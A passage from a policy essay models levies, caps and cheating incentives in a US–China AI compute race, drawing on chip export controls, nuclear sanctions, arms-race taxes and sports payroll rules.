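Gan chose, rather than measured, the value for how much a head start matters, setting it so that his three companies use half their compute for research. His results are very sensitive to this choice. Halving the value would cut the research share to 8%, and doubling it would raise the share to 95%, the most the model allows. He also assumes that the companies are competing for a commercial prize and that customers can switch to a later product. A government that fears a rival's first working system might care far more about a gap of a few months.

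### When one state has cheaper compute

The two states so far have been identical. Suppose instead that compute costs the leader 1 a unit and the follower 3, perhaps because export controls make advanced chips expensive for the follower. In a ratio contest each state buys until another unit is worth what it costs that state, so the leader's chance of being ahead works out as

(c2 + t) / (c1 + c2 + 2t)

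where c1 is the leader's cost and c2 the follower's. Without a levy the leader's chance is 3/4. With a levy of 3 on every unit, the costs become 4 and 6, and its chance falls to 6/10. The levy has quadrupled the leader's price but only doubled the follower's.

A proportional levy, which charges each state a percentage of what it pays for compute, keeps the ratio of the two states' prices the same. A levy of 150% raises prices of 1 and 3 to 2.5 and 7.5, and the leader's chance stays at 75%. With V at 400, both levies in the table cut total compute from 100 units to 40.

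| | Leader's units | Follower's units | Leader's chance | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No levy | 75 | 25 | 75% | 225 | 25 |
| Levy of 3 per unit | 24 | 16 | 60% | 144 | 64 |
| Levy of 150% of the price | 30 | 10 | 75% | 225 | 25 |

The leader loses 81 under the per-unit levy, and the follower gains 39. A leader that also cares about its rival's gains, as states do in Grieco's formula, would object more strongly than its own loss suggests. It would insist on a proportional levy, while the follower would want the per-unit levy. Two governments could therefore agree on how much compute to allow but not on how to tax it.

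The per-unit levy is easier to verify in practice because an inspector can count chips. A proportional levy depends on what a state paid for them, and a government that buys from a chipmaker it controls can report any price it likes.

A levy helps the follower catch up only to the extent that the follower's disadvantage comes from paying more for compute. If both states pay the same for chips but the leader's algorithms get three times as much out of each one, a per-unit levy raises both states' costs by the same percentage, and the leader keeps its 75% chance of being ahead.

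In the difference contest with rising costs, even a per-unit levy does not change the gap between the two states. Both value an extra unit equally, so if their costs rise at the same rate, the follower ends up two units behind the leader at any levy at which both still buy. There would then be little reason to dispute the form of the levy, though the two governments might not know which contest they were in.

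### Taxing the winnings instead of the compute

A government could also tax a state's gains from the race instead of its purchases. Suppose a levy takes half of each state's net gain (the prize, if it wins, minus its spending) and pays back half of any net loss, which economists call full loss offset. If V is 400 and each state buys 100 units, the winner has a net gain of 300 and pays 150. The loser has a net loss of 100 and gets 50 back.

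This levy has no effect on the race because it halves each state's expected payoff for every amount of compute it might buy. The best amount is unchanged, so both states still buy 100 units. If the collector taxed gains but refunded nothing to the loser, spending on compute would become riskier, and each state would buy 80 units.

In *Taxation of rent-seeking activities* (1999), the economists Amihai Glazer and Kai Konrad studied taxes on companies that spend money competing for a government favour, such as a licence or a subsidy. They considered taxes on profits and taxes on spending, both in contests that the highest bidder wins and in contests where a company's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. They identified conditions under which a tax raises money without reducing either the companies' efforts or their profits.

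A tax like this is ideal for a government that only wants revenue, because nobody is worse off for paying it. It may not help a government that wants to slow a race, because a levy can raise a lot of money without changing how hard anyone competes, as the levy on net gains does in the example. The levy of 3 per unit reduces compute, but each state still spends 100 in money on the contest, as it did before.

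In practice, nobody could levy a charge on a state for winning an AI race. Most of the winner's gain would be security or influence rather than money, and the winner would have good reason to understate it. A levy on compute at least applies to something an outsider can count.

### Whether less compute means a safer race

A levy on frontier AI is meant to reduce the danger, but getting developers to buy less compute doesn't guarantee that. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers who buy compute and divide it between making their systems more capable and safer. Each developer's chance of winning is its share of the total performance. If there is a disaster, nobody gets the prize and each developer suffers a further loss.

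In Jensen and colleagues' model, performance grows with the compute used for it, raised to the power β. Safety grows with the compute used for safety, raised to the power α, but shrinks as performance rises, by an amount that depends on θ. A high θ means that more capable systems are much harder to make safe. They found that when developers are identical, more expensive compute makes a disaster less likely if and only if θ is greater than α/β.

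Suppose a levy halves the compute used for both performance and safety research. Performance falls, which makes the systems easier to control, but there is also less safety research. Let α and β both be 0.5, so that four times the compute doubles either output. If θ is 2, the easier control outweighs the lost research, and the odds of avoiding disaster rise by about 41%. If θ is 0.5, the lost research matters more, and the odds fall by about 16%. In the full model, developers also change how they divide their compute, but the levy still helps only when θ is above α/β, which is 1 in this example.

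Jensen and colleagues solved the model by computer for many combinations of parameters. The result held each time, and they describe it as a robust observation rather than a theorem. The larger uncertainty is the real value of θ. They note that researchers know much less about how safety improves with compute than about how performance does. One study they cite found that language models trained to be harmless improved with size at a similar rate to models trained to be helpful. If that held for the dangers that matter most, a levy on all compute could make AI less safe.

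An exemption for safety research would be hard to enforce because the same chips can do safety research and other work. A developer could label a training run as safety research, and the collector would have to understand the work well enough to dispute the label.

Jensen and colleagues leave out time, and including it strengthens the case for a levy. In Gan's model, safety knowledge builds up month by month, and half the normal rate of learning needs no dedicated compute. A slower race therefore gives researchers longer to learn how to control each new system. In his starting scenario, three companies race for 18 months and the chance of a catastrophe is 75%. If a common rule delays all three by 12 months, the chance falls to 47%. These figures depend on the scenario, and in the same model, if nobody learned anything about safety over time, slowing down would only prolong exposure to dangerous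 systems.

The safety case for a levy depends on whether safety comes mainly from time or from compute. If people need time to study each generation of systems, a levy that slows everyone down is useful even when it cuts the safety budget. If safety research mostly means running large experiments, the levy reduces some of the research it was supposed to protect.

### A tax on weapons

*The Nuclear Arms Race and the Theory of Social Traps* (Costanza, 1984) proposed using a tax to end an earlier race between two states, the nuclear competition between the United States and the Soviet Union. It compared that race to the dollar auction, a game that the economist Martin Shubik invented. An auctioneer sells a dollar to the highest bidder, but the second-highest bidder must also pay his bid and gets nothing. Bidding almost always goes well past a dollar.

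Suppose you have bid 95 cents and someone else has bid a dollar. If you stop, you lose 95 cents. If you raise to $1.05 and win, you lose only 5 cents. Raising risks another 10 cents for a chance at the dollar, so it seems worthwhile if you think you have more than a 10% chance of winning. Your opponent then faces the same choice. In the contest models above, the two states' combined spending never averages more than the prize, because each state chooses once and would buy nothing if it expected to lose money. Bidders who treat past bids as lost can spend far more.

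Costanza proposed a Pigouvian tax on new weapons, equal to the difference between what they cost to build and the much greater harm they would do if used. In the auction, the tax multiplies the new bid. With a multiplier above 1.86, the bid of $1.05 costs more than $1.95, so even if you were certain to win the dollar, you would lose more than the 95 cents you would lose by stopping. He tried this in classrooms and reported that it was very effective at stopping the bidding at any level.

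The figure of 1.86 comes from taxing the new bid but not the old one. If the tax had applied from the start, you would owe it on your 95 cents whether or not you continued, and raising would cost you only another 10 cents plus tax. The multiplier would have to exceed 10 before a guaranteed win stopped being worth it. A surprise levy on a state's whole stock of weapons can therefore stop the race at a much lower rate than a levy the state has been paying all along. For AI, a levy on all the compute a state holds might stop a race that a levy on new chips would not, but only if the state didn't see it coming and buy early.

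Costanza worried more about taxing only one side. He saw the peace movements in western Europe and the United States as attempts to raise the cost of nuclear weapons, and he noted the common objection that they raised it for only one bidder. The taxed side may then value the prize more, because it now wants even more to keep the other side from winning.

In the ratio contest, this could completely undo a levy. If V is 400 for both states and only one pays a levy of 3 per unit, that state buys 16 units while its rival buys 64. Its chance of being ahead falls from 50% to 20%, and its payoff drops from 100 to 16. If the danger of losing then made it value being ahead four times as much, both states would go back to buying 100 units. The levy's only effect would be to collect 300 from the state that agreed to pay it.

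Recent models of AI competition show a similar danger when one state holds back alone. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes a leading country with a follower six months behind it. If the leader stops completely, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because it learns much of what it knows from the leader and has less left to learn as the gap closes. A leader that only slows down can still lose its place if it advances more slowly than the follower can through its own research. Jensen and colleagues found that giving one developer a moderate price advantage can make a disaster more likely, because its rival cuts corners on safety to keep up.

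Someone also has to collect the levy from both states. In the dollar auction the auctioneer could do it, but Costanza pointed out that an auctioneer with that much power could end the game. No such authority exists over nuclear powers. Costanza suggested that a large group of countries without nuclear weapons might impose the levy together by threatening to cut off trade, especially in natural resources.

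A later proposal would have arms exporters collect the levy. Levine and Smith (1995), in *The Arms Trade and Arms Control*, modelled a few countries that export arms and many that buy them out of fear of their neighbours. They used the model to assess a plan for the exporters to form a cartel, tax their sales and give the proceeds to the buyers. Advanced chips also come from a few suppliers, so a tax at the point of sale could in principle reach most of the world's compute. But the exporters in the arms plan are outside the rivalry they tax, whereas the United States is both a leading competitor in AI and the government that licenses many of the chip sales. A tax on exported chips would fall on China but not on American companies, which is the one-sided levy that Costanza warned about.

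Even a levy on both states fails if the money comes back to whoever paid it. National proposals generally keep the revenue at home. Faivre and Cen, for example, describe a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders that would use a one-time tax on large AI companies to start a public wealth fund. If a state's treasury receives the whole levy of 3, an extra unit of compute still costs the country only 1, and a government set on being ahead will want the full 100 units. Pooling the revenue and splitting it equally only partly solves this, because each state still gets back half of what it pays and buys 40 units instead of 25. The levy keeps its full force only when a state's refund doesn't depend on what it paid. The money could go to poorer countries, as Costanza suggested, or each state could receive what its rival paid, although few governments would agree to finance a rival they were trying to beat.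 A treasury can also return the money less openly, through research contracts or cheap electricity for the companies that paid the levy.

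## How determined states have responded to higher costs

Since 2022 the United States has made advanced chips scarcer and more expensive for China, which is the closest anyone has come to charging a state more for competing in AI. It is an imperfect test of a levy because the United States doesn't pay the cost it imposes, whereas a uniform levy would fall on both states. Beijing has also been holding down its own companies' purchases, so a fall in orders doesn't measure how China responds to price.

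### Scarce chips in China

The United States bans sales of the best chips to China instead of taxing them, but a ban also raises the price of the chips that still get through. At the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were offering a server with eight H200 chips for more than 6 million yuan, or about $900,000. That was roughly three times the price a year earlier, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan. Both prices came from one unnamed source, so they are only a rough guide to the shadow price of compute in China. They probably also include payment to intermediaries for the risk of breaking the rules.

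Chinese companies have responded by paying more and looking for other supplies. They have bought through intermediaries, rented American chips in South-East Asian data centres and ordered weaker chips that Washington allows. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of one such product, Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics card, with a combined list price of over $35 billion. The leaders of Chinese laboratories complain of a shortage, so the controls have probably still left China with less compute than it wanted. The size of the reduction is unknown because nobody can observe how much China would have bought without the controls.

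### The 25% charge on the H200

In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, and he wanted the government to receive 25% of the sales. The American constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the charge is legally an import duty. A White House proclamation of 14 January 2026, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products*, set the duty at 25% of the chips' value under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which allows a president to restrict imports that threaten national security.

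The United States can charge an import duty on chips bound for China because the chips pass through the country on the way. Factories outside the United States make them, and the seller must bring them in for an independent test before it can get an export licence, according to *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* (2026), an analysis by the law firm White & Case. The duty is due when the chips enter and is not refunded when they leave. Chips for American data centres, start-ups and research are exempt, so in practice the duty applies only to chips on their way to China.

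The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) also limited quantity by requiring an exporter to certify that its shipments of a chip to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States. China therefore faced both a proportional levy and a cap, while American buyers of the same chip faced neither.

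The charge has raised prices much less than scarcity has. If an H200 server cost about 2 million yuan in late 2025, a 25% charge on the whole server would have added 500,000 yuan. The price rose by about 4 million yuan, so the charge accounts for at most an eighth of the increase.

### Why the orders dried up

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company had stopped shipping them, but gave no reason. Bessent said on 20 November that he had seen "a paucity of orders" from China for the H200. Given the earlier sales and the halt in shipments, this is weak evidence that the 25% charge had put buyers off.

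The Chinese government kept out most of Nvidia's H200 chips even though Chinese companies were willing to pay three times the old price for them. About 600,000 were sitting in Hong Kong in early November because the government would not approve large imports, CNA reported, although several big internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said that China had largely refused delivery even before Nvidia stopped shipping the chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

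The Chinese government acted because it was reluctant to depend on American technology. Officials wanted companies to use Chinese processors for running AI models and keep imported chips for training them. Beijing has also invested in making those processors. In May 2024 it started the third phase of its national chip investment fund with 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that local governments were cutting electricity bills by up to half for large data centres that used Chinese chips, which need more power to do the same work.

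These subsidies make domestic compute cheaper, which partly offsets the cost the United States has added to imported compute. They may not be enough, and Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind. But a state that wants to be ahead in ten years may accept less compute today to avoid depending on its rival, so the low orders are consistent with a very large V.

A uniform levy would give China less reason to switch suppliers, because Chinese chips would carry the same charge as American ones. That assumes inspectors could count the chips China makes for itself, which is much harder than counting imports.

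### The November restrictions

Under the limits on rented chips that Washington announced on 16 November, exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. That amount is equal to about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The same threshold applies to companies from Macau and 21 other listed countries.

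The licence requirement can apply to chips that a data centre already owns. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that an operator must get permission before it starts renting such chips to Chinese companies above the threshold. The rule followed a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that ran data centres in South-East Asia for Chinese customers. American officials suspected it of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026).

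The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, expected no effect on total revenue because other customers were already waiting for the chips. If she is right, the rule will change who gets the compute without reducing how much the world buys. That may suit a government that wants to stay ahead of China, but it would not slow frontier AI as a whole.

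The chip controls have so far shown that a state under pressure from a rival will look for other suppliers and pay to create its own. They are much weaker evidence of what two states would do if both paid the same charge, because China has never been in that position.

### Sanctions on nuclear programmes

The political scientist Nicholas Miller argued in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that American sanctions have deterred states from starting nuclear weapons programmes but have rarely stopped a programme under way. He dates this deterrent effect to the late 1970s, when Congress passed laws that made sanctions a predictable result of seeking the bomb.

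Miller used statistics on nuclear programmes from 1950 to 2000, a list of the cases in which the United States had imposed sanctions, and histories of the South Korean and Taiwanese programmes. He explains the apparent failure of sanctions as a selection effect. A government that depends heavily on American trade and protection expects sanctions to hurt and doesn't start a programme. The governments that start anyway mostly have little to lose, so sanctions nearly always seem to fail when the United States imposes them, and a count of only those cases leaves out the governments that never started.

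Pakistan started its programme after losing a war to India in 1971, and accelerated it after India tested a nuclear device in 1974. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, who led Pakistan for most of the 1970s, had already promised his people would eat grass if necessary to get a bomb. The United States cut off most aid in 1979 because Pakistan was building a uranium enrichment plant. Then the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and in 1981 the Reagan administration offered Pakistan $3.2 billion over six years in return for help against the Soviet army.

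By the time Washington cut off aid again, in 1990, Pakistan could already make a nuclear weapon. It tested several in May 1998, about two weeks after India did, although its economy was weak and President Clinton had offered it aid if it held back. Washington imposed new sanctions, eased many of them within months and lifted most of the rest in 2001, when it needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan again. Pakistan's leaders could reasonably expect any sanctions to be temporary, which made the expected cost lower than the laws provided for.

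North Korea has borne higher economic costs for longer. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions after the country's first nuclear test in 2006 and tightened them sharply in 2016 and 2017, banning North Korean exports of coal, iron, seafood and textiles. China's recorded imports from North Korea fell by almost 90% in 2018, and South Korea's central bank estimated that the North's economy shrank by about 4% that year. Even so, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2025 that North Korea had about 50 nuclear warheads.

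South Korea gave up its attempt to build nuclear weapons. President Park Chung-hee started a secret programme in the early 1970s, after the United States withdrew some of its troops from the country, and arranged to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. In 1975 American officials threatened to block loans for a nuclear power station and to reconsider the alliance. Park's government cancelled the purchase early the next year, although some related research continued.

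South Korea had much more to lose than North Korea, because it relied on the United States for its defence as well as its trade. But the alliance also reduced its need for a bomb. The main difficulty with Miller's evidence is that many states that are exposed to sanctions because they depend on the United States also have American protection, so it is hard to say how much of their restraint came from the threat of sanctions and how much from feeling safe. In the model, protection lowers V, while sanctions raise the cost of competing for it.

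Sanctions also differ from a levy because a state incurs them for having a programme at all, whatever its size. In the ratio contest from the previous section, with V at 400, a state that matches its rival's 100 units expects a net gain of 100, so it will not start if it expects sanctions to cost more than that. Once it has bought the 100 units, it cannot recover the money, and its even chance of the prize is still worth 200. Sanctions then have to cost more than 200 to make it quit. Stopping a state with V at 4,000 from starting, or making it quit later, would take sanctions ten times as heavy.

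This is a second reason, besides Miller's selection effect, why threats might work better before a programme starts. For AI, both reasons suggest that a charge would more easily deter countries that have not yet begun to compete at the frontier than stop the United States or China, which have already built much of what they need.

### How military spending responds to price

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage change in the quantity bought when the price rises by 1%. It is −1 in the ratio contest and about −0.01 for the basic price of a unit in the earlier example of a difference contest. A good estimate for weapons would help show which model is closer to a real security rivalry.

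There is no agreed estimate of how military spending responds to higher prices. Economists who study military budgets have good data on national income and on what allies and rivals spend, but few countries publish a separate price index for defence. Many studies assume that military prices rise at the same rate as prices in general, which removes the price term from the equation. Even with a good index, a government often pays more per weapon because it has asked for a better one, not because the same weapon has become more expensive.

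The end of the Cold War is a cruder test, since it changed the rivalry more abruptly than it changed prices. *An Economic Strategy to Control Arms Proliferation*, a late-1990s essay in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that American spending on major weapons systems then fell by about 40% from its 1980s peak. According to the essay, "money was no object" when the United States bought security during the Cold War, but officials paid much more attention to price afterwards.

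In the ratio contest, a 40% fall in V would cut spending on weapons by 40%. With V unchanged, a levy would have had to add two-thirds to the price of every weapon to produce the same cut. The actual fall in spending suggests that V matters a great deal, but it comes from one country at one moment, and the armed forces had bought so much equipment in the 1980s that they might have bought less in the 1990s anyway. It also does not show how governments would have responded to a higher price while the Soviet Union still existed.

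The essay also describes how European governments with smaller budgets encouraged their companies to export more fighters, because domestic sales alone could not cover the high cost of developing them. The author worried that this would spread advanced weapons and eventually force the United States to develop better ones. A levy on AI could have a similar side effect if developers tried to recover the cost by selling their most capable systems to more customers.

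### What a year's delay costs a company

Companies build most of the data centres in the race, and their calculations are easier to study than a government's. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, models the finances of a 100-megawatt AI data centre in each of ten countries. It projects construction costs, chips, electricity, taxes and revenue over twelve years, and values the American version at about $10 billion.

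| Change to the American data centre | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | $543 million |
| Electricity costs twice as much | $441 million |
| Loss of typical state tax incentives | $338 million |
| Three-month delay | $178 million |
| Moderate tariffs on servers | $172 million |

The data centre earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity, so a year's delay postpones well over $2 billion of revenue. The company loses much less than that, because most of the money still arrives later and it can often put off paying for the chips. By these figures, a company would rather pay a moderate tariff than wait even three months, and would pay double for electricity to open a year sooner.

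Phillips-Robins and colleagues call their conclusions tentative because much of the relevant data is private and many of the assumptions are open to dispute. They trust the general pattern more than any particular figure. They also note that a developer who opens sooner can train better models and win more customers, which gives companies in a race another reason to hurry.

A modest charge would therefore do little to slow construction, and governments could slow it much more by delaying permits and power connections. But the levies in the earlier examples doubled or quadrupled the price of compute. Servers account for most of the capital cost of a data centre, so a levy of that size would probably cost the owner far more than a year's delay.

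The model also measures what a company loses when it alone is late. If every company had to wait a year, none would fall behind the others, and each would mainly lose the value of earning revenue sooner. A delay that applies to everyone should therefore meet less resistance than the figures suggest, as long as each company believes the others are waiting too.

### Baseball's luxury tax

Professional sport is one of the few fields where competitors for rank face both levies and caps. Teams want to finish above each other, and a team that spends more on players takes some of the best ones from its rivals. Major League Baseball taxes teams with large payrolls, while the National Football League caps payrolls.

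Baseball's tax, usually called the luxury tax, applies only to the part of a payroll above a threshold, which was $241 million in 2025. The basic rate is 20% the first time a team exceeds the threshold, 30% for a second year in a row and 50% from the third year on. Teams more than $20 million over the threshold also pay surcharges. The Los Angeles Dodgers had a taxable payroll of about $417 million in 2025 and paid the highest rates.

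| Part of the Dodgers' 2025 payroll above the threshold | Rate | Tax |
|---|---|---|
| First $20 million | 50% | $10.0 million |
| Next $20 million | 62% | $12.4 million |
| Next $20 million | 95% | $19.0 million |
| Remaining $116.3 million | 110% | $127.9 million |

The Dodgers' tax bill came to about $169 million, a record. By the end, every extra dollar they paid a player cost them $2.10, and they kept spending. They won the championship that year and the year before. A large tax bill doesn't guarantee a high rank, though, as the New York Mets paid about $101 million in tax in 2023 and failed to reach the play-offs.

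The tax affects other teams more. Nine of the thirty paid it in 2025. The rest stayed below the threshold, although some have payrolls so small that they would have done so without a tax. Even rich teams respond to the higher rates for repeat offenders. The New York Yankees paid every year from 2003 to 2017, then dropped below the threshold in 2018 to reset their rate, as the Dodgers did. Both later went back above it. A levy that rises with each year of high spending may lead a determined competitor to pause for a year but not to give up.

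Economists disagree about what luxury taxes in sports achieve. Rodney Fort and James Quirk, in *Cross-Subsidization, Incentives, and Outcomes in Professional Team Sports Leagues* (1995), compared the ways leagues try to help weaker teams and concluded that only an enforceable salary cap could be expected to both keep those teams solvent and make competition more even. Helmut Dietl, Markus Lang and Stephan Werner (2010) were more favourable to luxury taxes. In their theoretical model, the tax makes a league more balanced but also raises teams' total spending on players. A levy on compute could similarly make an AI race closer without reducing total spending.

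Baseball differs from an AI race in ways that make its tax work better. The league sees every contract, and teams cannot leave it and still compete for the championship. The supply of good players is also limited, so a tax mostly changes what they earn and which teams they play for, rather than the amount of talent. Chips are somewhat similar in the short run because factories take years to build, so a levy might at first reduce Nvidia's profits more than the amount of compute.

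### American football's cap

In 2025 the NFL limited each team to $279.2 million in player costs, so even an owner willing to pay twice that to win could not. Baseball's largest payroll that year was more than four times its smallest, a gap that the NFL's cap and minimum-spending rules make impossible.

Even a hard salary cap leaves teams some room to spend more now. If a player receives a $50 million signing bonus with a five-year contract, the team can pay him immediately but count only $10 million a year against the cap. The team can then spend well over the cap in cash this year, but it has less room under the cap later. A cap on AI compute would need a similar accounting rule for chips that a state buys in one year and uses for several.

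Some teams have also broken the rules outright. Between 1996 and 1998, the Denver Broncos made about $29 million in deferred payments to two of their stars, John Elway and Terrell Davis, outside the cap rules. The team won the championship in the 1997 and 1998 seasons. The league fined it $968,000 in 2001 and $950,000 in 2004 and took away a draft pick each time. The Broncos said the payments had given them no competitive advantage, and they kept both titles.

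## Why the same rivalry makes a cap worth cheating on

The Denver Broncos paid their stars in secret because they could not legally spend more under the salary cap. Under a tax like baseball's, they could have made the same payments openly and paid the league the tax. A cap on AI compute would similarly tempt a state that wants to be ahead to exceed it in secret. The ratio contest, in which a state's chance of being ahead equals its share of the two states' compute, gives an idea of how strong that temptation would be.

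### What one more unit is worth

Suppose two states agree to a cap of K units each and both obey it. As before, one more unit would raise a state's chance of being ahead by about 1/(4K), which is worth V/(4K), and would cost c. The shadow price of the cap is therefore

V/(4K) − c

If K is 25 and c is 1, the shadow price is 3 when V is 400 and 39 when V is 4,000. These equal the levies that hold each state to 25 units. To stop a state there, a levy must charge everything the next unit is worth beyond its cost, which is also what the state forgoes on that unit under a cap of 25.

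A higher V therefore strains a levy and a cap equally, but the regulator can see the strain only under the levy, because it can tell from the states' purchases when the levy is too low. Under a cap of 25, both states report 25 units whether the next unit is worth 3 or 39 to them.

### The best secret breach

A state that decided to cheat would not stop at one extra unit. If its rival stays at K, a state with x units has a chance of x/(x + K), and the next unit adds about K/(x + K)² to it. The state gains from buying more until V times that increase equals c, which happens when its total compute reaches

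√(VK/c) − K

At a V of 400, the cheating state runs 75 units instead of 25, which raises its chance of being ahead to 75%. At a V of 4,000, it runs 291 units and its chance of being ahead is 92%.

| Payoff to one state, with a cap of 25 units | V = 400 | V = 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Both states obey | 175 | 1,975 |
| This state cheats and its rival obeys | 225 | 3,392 |
| This state obeys and its rival cheats | 75 | 291 |
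| No cap, and both states race | 100 | 1,000 |

A state that cheats alone gains 50 ($5 billion) in the first case and about 1,417 ($142 billion) in the second. V is 10 times larger in the second case, but the gain is 28 times larger. As V grows, the gain approaches half of V, because the state can raise its chance of winning from one half to nearly one by spending an amount that is small relative to V.

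This is a prisoner's dilemma, and suspicion makes it worse. If a state with a V of 4,000 believes that its rival is already secretly running 291 units, it gains about 1,840 by breaking the cap, compared with 1,417 if it believes the rival is complying. A false report of cheating might therefore lead a state to break a cap it would otherwise have kept.

States can cheat on a levy too, by hiding compute from the collector. At a V of 400 and a levy of 3, a state that hid all its compute would gain 125. That is more than it would gain by breaking the cap, because it would also avoid a bill of 75. The levy works better than the cap only with states that dislike it but are willing to pay.

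### What secrecy costs

The figures so far are based on hidden compute costing the same as declared compute, but a state would also have to pay for concealment, smuggled chips or worse sites. If every hidden unit costs 3 instead of 1, the gain from cheating at a V of 400 falls from 50 to about 4, and at a cost of 4 it disappears. At a V of 4,000, tripling the cost still leaves a gain of about 1,050. The cost of secrecy would therefore deter a state with a modest stake but not one with a much larger stake.

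A cap may still slow down a state determined to cheat. In 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and two nuclear power reactors, and it later tried to enrich uranium in secret. In *Short-term versus long-term military planning*, Bar-El, Kagan and Tishler (2009) argue that the deal was a success despite its collapse, because North Korea had to work covertly "and, hence, very slowly". They put the cost at about $2.5 billion over eleven years, shared among 31 countries. Nobody knows whether North Korea would have tested a device before 2006 without the deal, but a cap that a state partly evades can hold its programme well below the level of an open race.

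### How large a penalty would have to be

Let q be the chance that others discover a hidden project in time to respond, and F everything the cheating state loses if they do, including the advantage it was hoping for. Cheating does not pay if

q × F > the gain from cheating

If q is 0.5, F must exceed 100 when V is 400, and about 2,835 when V is 4,000. The second figure is $284 billion. Western governments froze roughly that much of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022, and Russia kept fighting in Ukraine.

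Better detection reduces the penalty needed. When V is 4,000, a q of 0.9 lowers it to 1,575, while a q of 0.1 raises it to about 14,000. That is more than three times what the state would give to be certain of being ahead, and it is hard to think of a threat that large short of war. If discovery only forced the state back to the cap, F would equal the gain from cheating, and detection would have to be certain to deter it.

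### Why the agreement might hold anyway

High stakes also make the agreement more valuable. Without it, the two states spend heavily to cancel out each other's purchases, and that waste grows with V. In the table, obeying together beats racing by 75 at a V of 400 and by 975 at a V of 4,000. If the contest repeats every year, a state that cheats gains once but may lose those savings in every later year.

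Suppose each state threatens to return to the race for good if it catches the other cheating, and that it always finds out by the end of the year. At a V of 400, cheating brings 50 now and costs 75 in every year after that. Whether it pays depends on how much weight the state gives to next year's payoff compared with this year's. The two sides balance at a weight of 0.40. At a V of 4,000, cheating brings 1,417 and then costs 975 a year, and the weight needed is 0.59. The general formula is

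2(u − 2) / (3u − 2), where u = √(V/(cK))

A state never needs to give next year a weight above two thirds for the cap to hold, however large V becomes, because a state with a very large V gains about V/2 by cheating and then loses about V/4 every year. A government that discounts at 5% a year gives next year a weight of about 0.95. At a V of 4,000, it would gain from cheating only if the breach stayed hidden for about eleven years. At any V, the breach would have to stay hidden for more than eight years.

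The collapse of the agreement also serves as the penalty F. For a state that weights each year at 0.95 of the year before, losing 975 a year from next year onwards is equivalent to losing about 18,500 today, far more than the 2,835 needed when the chance of detection is one half. The other state can impose this penalty without a court by starting to buy compute again.

I think this is the best reason to believe a cap could survive a large V. Oddly, people who stress the stakes of the AI race rarely mention it.

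### When there is no next round

The argument requires later years in which cheating can be punished. If the states compete once for a permanent lead, the weight on the future is zero and only penalties from outside the contest can sustain the cap. If instead there is an even chance each year that some state wins for good, a weight of 0.95 falls to about 0.48, which is enough to sustain the cap when V is 400 but not when it is 4,000. Belief in a permanent lead, which accounted for most of V in the earlier estimates, therefore makes a cap harder to sustain because it raises the gain from cheating and shortens the future that might deter it.

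Punishment can also fail because the cheating state has become too strong. A state that secretly got far enough ahead might be able to disrupt its rival's data centres, or improve its own systems too quickly for the rival to catch up. The rival's threat to return to the race would then not deter it.

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, build a version of this problem into a model of repeated bargaining. One state may secretly try to arm, and in each period the attempt has some chance of succeeding. Once it succeeds, the newly armed state can demand better terms from then on. Leaving out discounting, their condition for an agreement to hold is roughly

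(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that the attempt succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring exposes an attempt. S is the total the agreement saves the two states, G is how much better off the state would be armed than punished, and k is the cost of trying. Suppose S is 100, λ is 0.2 and k is 10. Monitoring then has to expose an attempt 37.5% of the time if G is 300, and 75% of the time if G is 450. The faster a weapon can be built and the more it changes the balance of power, the closer the monitoring has to be.

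The threat to race for ever has a further weakness. Once the cheating is discovered, the victim too would be better off restoring the cap than racing. This gives it a reason to forgive, and a state that expects to be forgiven has less to fear from cheating.

### Soviet biological weapons

The Soviet biological weapons programme is the clearest case of a state secretly breaking a ban. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, and Britain proposed a treaty to ban such weapons worldwide. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), American and Soviet negotiators removed on-site verification from the British draft. At the end of 1971 the Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its own programme, and a few months later it signed the resulting treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention.

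The programme grew to between 40 and 50 research and production sites, plus a test range on an island in the Aral Sea. Some plants were ready to make thousands of tonnes of agent within a year of an order. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, by Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, counts 65,000 scientists, engineers and support staff.

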